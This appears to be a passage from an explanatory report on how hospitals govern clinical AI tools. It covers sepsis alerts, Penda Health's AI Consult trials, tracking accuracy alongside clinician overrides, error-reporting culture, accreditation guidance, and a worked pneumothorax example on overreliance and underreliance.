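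The 89% is more convincing, because it shows that staff can keep looking at alerts even when they reject most of them. The 1.85 hours is harder to interpret, because doctors probably confirm the most obvious cases fastest and would have treated those quickly anyway. Henry and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were, but this can't remove the problem completely.

Staff who had dealt with an alert before were more likely to respond to the next one. They may have learned from experience that the alerts were worth reading, or the staff who gained experience may have been those already willing to respond. Better accuracy could also be part of the explanation, because staff will stop reading an alert that is nearly always wrong, however much the hospital involves them. Wong and colleagues note that TREWS and Duke University's Sepsis Watch have generally reported better accuracy than Epic's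 second version.

Involving clinicians can improve the tool as well as their attitudes to it. Nurses know that a patient's pulse is often high for harmless reasons in the first hours after surgery, so a hospital that asks them before launch can delay the alert for those patients. Training can then use the failures found in the local tests, mixed with successes. For Epic's model, one obvious case to include is a patient who arrives with sepsis and has no score yet.

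### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see most patients on their own. Penda built decision trees into its record software, but they were too rigid for the variety of patients. It then tried an LLM that commented on a visit when the clinician asked. Penda checked 100 randomly chosen cases from that version for safety before developing the tool further.

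The current tool, AI Consult, checks the notes as the clinician types them and comments unprompted. If the notes suggest an incorrect or harmful decision, it shows a red alert. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who listened to an infant's heart because of the tool and heard a whoosh that suggested a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. She said she would have missed it on any other day. AI Consult resembles the second reader described earlier because it doesn't give the clinician a diagnosis to start from.

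*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports the first large test, which compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. The researchers are from Penda and OpenAI, which supplies the model. Clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues attribute this partly to active deployment, meaning that Penda encouraged its staff to use the tool instead of just switching it on.

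A randomised trial followed in 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and added no incentives to use it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other.

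The raw failure rate was higher with AI, but after adjustment the odds of failure were lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The two results can differ because the trial randomised clinicians, not patients, and the clinics were unevenly represented in the two groups. The busiest clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other group, while another clinic contributed 90 to the AI group and 585 to the other. If treatment failed more often at clinics with many AI patients, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. The trial didn't establish a benefit, because the plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

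Reviewers who read 2,000 records were more likely to judge the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and the treatment plan (1.71) appropriate in the AI group. But the groups did not differ in prescribing for fever and malaria or in diagnosing high blood pressure. The tool may have improved decisions that the trial didn't track separately, or it may have improved the notes more than the care, since a clinician prompted to write down her reasons will look better to a reviewer even if she treats the patient exactly as before.

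The two Penda studies can both be right, because most errors in primary care don't lead to treatment failure. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a treatment failure, a quarter of those failures come from a clinician's error, and the tool prevents 16% of such errors:

20 × 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.8

That is less than one failure per 1,000 patients, far too few for a trial of this size to detect.

An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and the rest as neutral. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 cases.

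Most of those 716 cases must be underreliance. Only 82 pieces of advice fell short of "safe and appropriate", and clinicians fully followed only 195. Even if all of these were among the 716, in at least 439 cases the clinician got good advice and followed it only partly or not at all, without good reason in the panel's view. But the panel judged from records, and a clinical officer may not have written down that the patient couldn't afford a test or had already refused it.

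These figures suggest that Penda had more to gain from helping its staff act on good alerts than from warning them about bad ones. It is less certain that active support would help them do so. The earlier study with active support found fewer errors, while the trial, which added none, found no clear benefit to patients, but the two studies also measured different outcomes. A direct test would give every clinician the tool and randomly choose who gets the support.

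Korom told TIME that Penda's leaders probably wouldn't want clinicians to work entirely without the tool. His colleague Sarah Kiptinness described plans to give each clinician feedback based on the AI's comments, such as that she is good with pregnant women but should read up on children's medicine. Such feedback could reduce her errors before any alert fires. But feedback that comes only from the AI will repeat its mistakes, so a senior clinician should check it first.

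### Watching accuracy and overrides together

Penda's panel judged whether the AI's advice was right and compared that with what the clinician did. Hospitals have to do this regularly, because either measure alone is ambiguous, as shown earlier for override rates.

Hospitals can also compare the direction of changes in a tool's accuracy and in how often staff override it. If accuracy falls and staff override the tool no more often than before, they probably haven't noticed, and overreliance is growing. If accuracy holds steady while overrides rise, staff are probably rejecting more correct advice. If accuracy falls and overrides rise, staff may have spotted the problem before the monitoring team did, and someone should ask them what they have seen.

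Clinicians can use the results only if they see them. A monthly report to a committee doesn't change what a night nurse thinks of an alert. A line beside the alert could show her that 13 of the last 100 patients it flagged on her ward had sepsis, down from 20 a year ago.

### Reporting errors without fear

Monitoring misses errors that nobody thought to count, so hospitals also depend on staff to report what they notice. Staff will do that only if they can voice doubts and admit mistakes without being punished or humiliated, which is known as psychological safety. For example, a junior doctor has to be able to admit to accepting the AI's answer without looking at the scan.

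Much of the evidence that willingness to report errors matters comes from errors that don't involve AI. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, compared nursing units and found that better-led units had higher recorded rates of drug errors, probably because nurses there were more willing to report them. A rise in reported AI errors may likewise be a good sign. If a hospital treats it as a failure, staff will soon report fewer errors, even though just as many occur.

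The benefit for AI use is inferred from this older research. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* repeats the advice that hospitals should foster a supportive culture, but it doesn't measure whether this changes how staff use AI. The inference is plausible for overreliance, since staff who hear about a tool's mistakes know what to look for. It is weaker for underreliance, because a doctor who harmed a patient by rejecting a correct warning has more to be ashamed of than one who caught an AI mistake, and so is less likely to report what happened. Reports will then consist mostly of the AI's failures, and staff who read them may come to distrust a good tool.

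A hospital can correct for this by asking for both kinds of report and by giving the number of cases. "The tool found 48 of 50 bleeds this month, and we dismissed three of those 48" is more useful than "The tool missed two bleeds this month," which sounds alarming. Researchers could test whether psychological safety changes reliance by introducing blame-free reporting on randomly chosen wards and comparing relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance there with the other wards.

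### Switching a tool off

Withdrawing a tool is easier if the hospital sets the conditions before launch, when nobody's reputation depends on the tool yet. A sepsis team might agree to switch off any alert if fewer than one in ten flagged patients has sepsis. Under that rule, all four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study would have kept the second version of Epic's sepsis tool, because at least 13% of flagged patients at each system had sepsis. At least one system would have dropped the first version, for which the lowest share was 7%.

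Old tools tend to stay in use without such a rule. According to Epic, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, almost three years after the company released the second. Some may have tested it and found that it worked for them, while others may have had no one responsible for checking.

After a hospital switches off an AI tool, staff may keep relying on it. Nurses who have had a sepsis alert for five years may still take the absence of an alert as reassurance. The hospital has to tell every shift that the alert is gone, and check whether staff now recognise sepsis later than before. Explaining why it was removed also gives staff a reason to trust the next tool, because removing a bad alert is some evidence that the hospital tests the ones it keeps.

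### Current guidance, and how many hospitals test locally

The Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits most US health systems, issued guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a membership group. ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* reports that it covers local validation and monitoring. A summary by the law firm Katten, *New Joint Commission Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, adds that hospitals should name the people responsible for monitoring each tool and have a process for reporting errors. The guidance also encourages hospitals to share voluntary, blinded reports of safety events with the rest of the industry. It isn't binding, according to *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues.

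CHAI followed this in May 2026 with playbooks from more than 150 contributors, covering eight areas that include managing a tool from purchase onwards, dealing with suppliers, and education and feedback for staff (Coalition for Health AI, 2026). In June, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for the responsible use of AI. It covers a hospital's governance, data management, efforts to reduce risk and bias, monitoring, and training and transparency, but doesn't certify any AI product (Joint Commission, 2026).

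Hackensack Meridian Health, which has 18 hospitals in New Jersey, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certificate (Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026)). Its chief digital officer said in TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification* that it set up its AI committees before bringing AI into patient care. The certificate therefore went to a system that was already well organised, which is little evidence of whether certification improves one that isn't. A hospital could also have good committees, training and monitoring and still not know how often its doctors accept wrong AI advice or reject correct advice.

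In the 2024 survey that Chang and colleagues analysed, 82% of US hospitals with predictive AI said they had tested at least some of their models for accuracy, and 71% said they had tested all or most, up from 63% a year earlier. In the same survey, 57% said they had tested all or most of their models for bias, and 58% said they monitored all or most after launch.

Using the same survey, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) found in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* that 46.7% of hospitals with predictive models carried out all three checks on most or all of their models, and 32.6% carried out none of the three that widely. The two analyses include slightly different hospitals, so their percentages don't match exactly.

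These figures are probably too favourable. The hospitals reported on themselves, and only about half of those surveyed replied. The survey doesn't show how large the tests were or whether any clinician saw the results. In Chang and colleagues' analysis, 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" when asked about accuracy tests, and they made up nearly all the hospitals that didn't say yes. The survey is meant for the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested the sepsis alert, a doctor on the ward is unlikely to know either.

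LLMs have since spread faster than these checks. Richwine and colleagues found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from about 32% in 2024, mostly to write up consultations. Fifty-four percent used some form of AI for clinical decision support. Hospitals that can test a risk score have some of the skills to test an LLM, but an LLM answers in free text that changes with the question, so someone has to read the answer to judge whether it is right.

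### A hypothetical case: three departments and one missed pneumothorax

Suppose a hospital's AI tool checks chest X-rays for pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the chest and collapses part of a lung. The tool finds 90% of cases on ordinary X-rays but only 50% on bedside X-rays taken with a portable machine. A doctor inserts a line into a vein near an intensive care patient's collarbone, a procedure that sometimes punctures the lung. A bedside X-ray taken afterward shows a small pneumothorax, but the tool doesn't mark it.

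In a department that relies blindly on its AI tool, the radiologist sees that the tool has marked nothing, glances at the position of the line and reports a normal lung. That night the patient struggles to breathe and needs an emergency chest drain. Later that month, reviewers blame the radiologist for carelessness. Nobody asks what the tool showed, so nobody looks for other patients it missed. When the contract comes up for renewal, the head of department points out that the radiologists agree with the tool 98% of the time, though this mostly reflects how rarely they check it, and buys the version for rib fractures as well.

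In a department that rejects AI out of fear, the radiologist never looks at the tool's results. She finds the pneumothorax on the X-ray herself, and the patient gets a drain in time. When she later learns that the tool missed it, she tells everyone. That month, the tool correctly marks a pneumothorax on an ordinary X-ray that a tired colleague has reported as normal, and he dismisses the mark because "it can't even find the obvious ones." At the next purchase, the department turns down every AI reader without testing any, including one that does well on bedside X-rays.

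In a department where trust in AI is informed, a radiologist knows from local tests that the tool is weak on bedside X-rays. She reads a bedside X-ray carefully before she looks at the tool's result, suspects a pneumothorax, and asks for an ultrasound, which confirms it. Reporting the tool's miss takes her two minutes, and nobody treats the report as a complaint. That month, a colleague rereads the last 200 bedside X-rays and finds that the tool missed 9 of 19 pneumothorax cases. The department hides the tool's all-clear results on bedside X-rays but still shows its marks, and changes nothing for ordinary X-rays. At the next purchase, it asks each supplier for separate results on bedside X-rays and tests the best two tools without showing clinicians their output before it signs a contract.

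On the Tuesday itself, the second and third departments did equally well. The difference shows over a year. Suppose each department sees 100 cases of pneumothorax, 80 on ordinary X-rays and 20 on bedside ones, and its radiologists find 80% of either kind when they read carefully. The first department finds only what the tool marks:

80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.5 = 82

The second finds what its radiologists find alone, which is 80. In the third, the radiologists read carefully and also accept the tool's correct marks. If their misses and the tool's are unrelated, they find about 96:

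80 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.2) + 20 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 96.4

Their misses probably do overlap, because a faint pneumothorax is hard for both. With the greatest possible overlap, the tool would add nothing on bedside X-rays and the radiologists would add nothing on ordinary ones, and the department would still find 88:

80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.8 = 88
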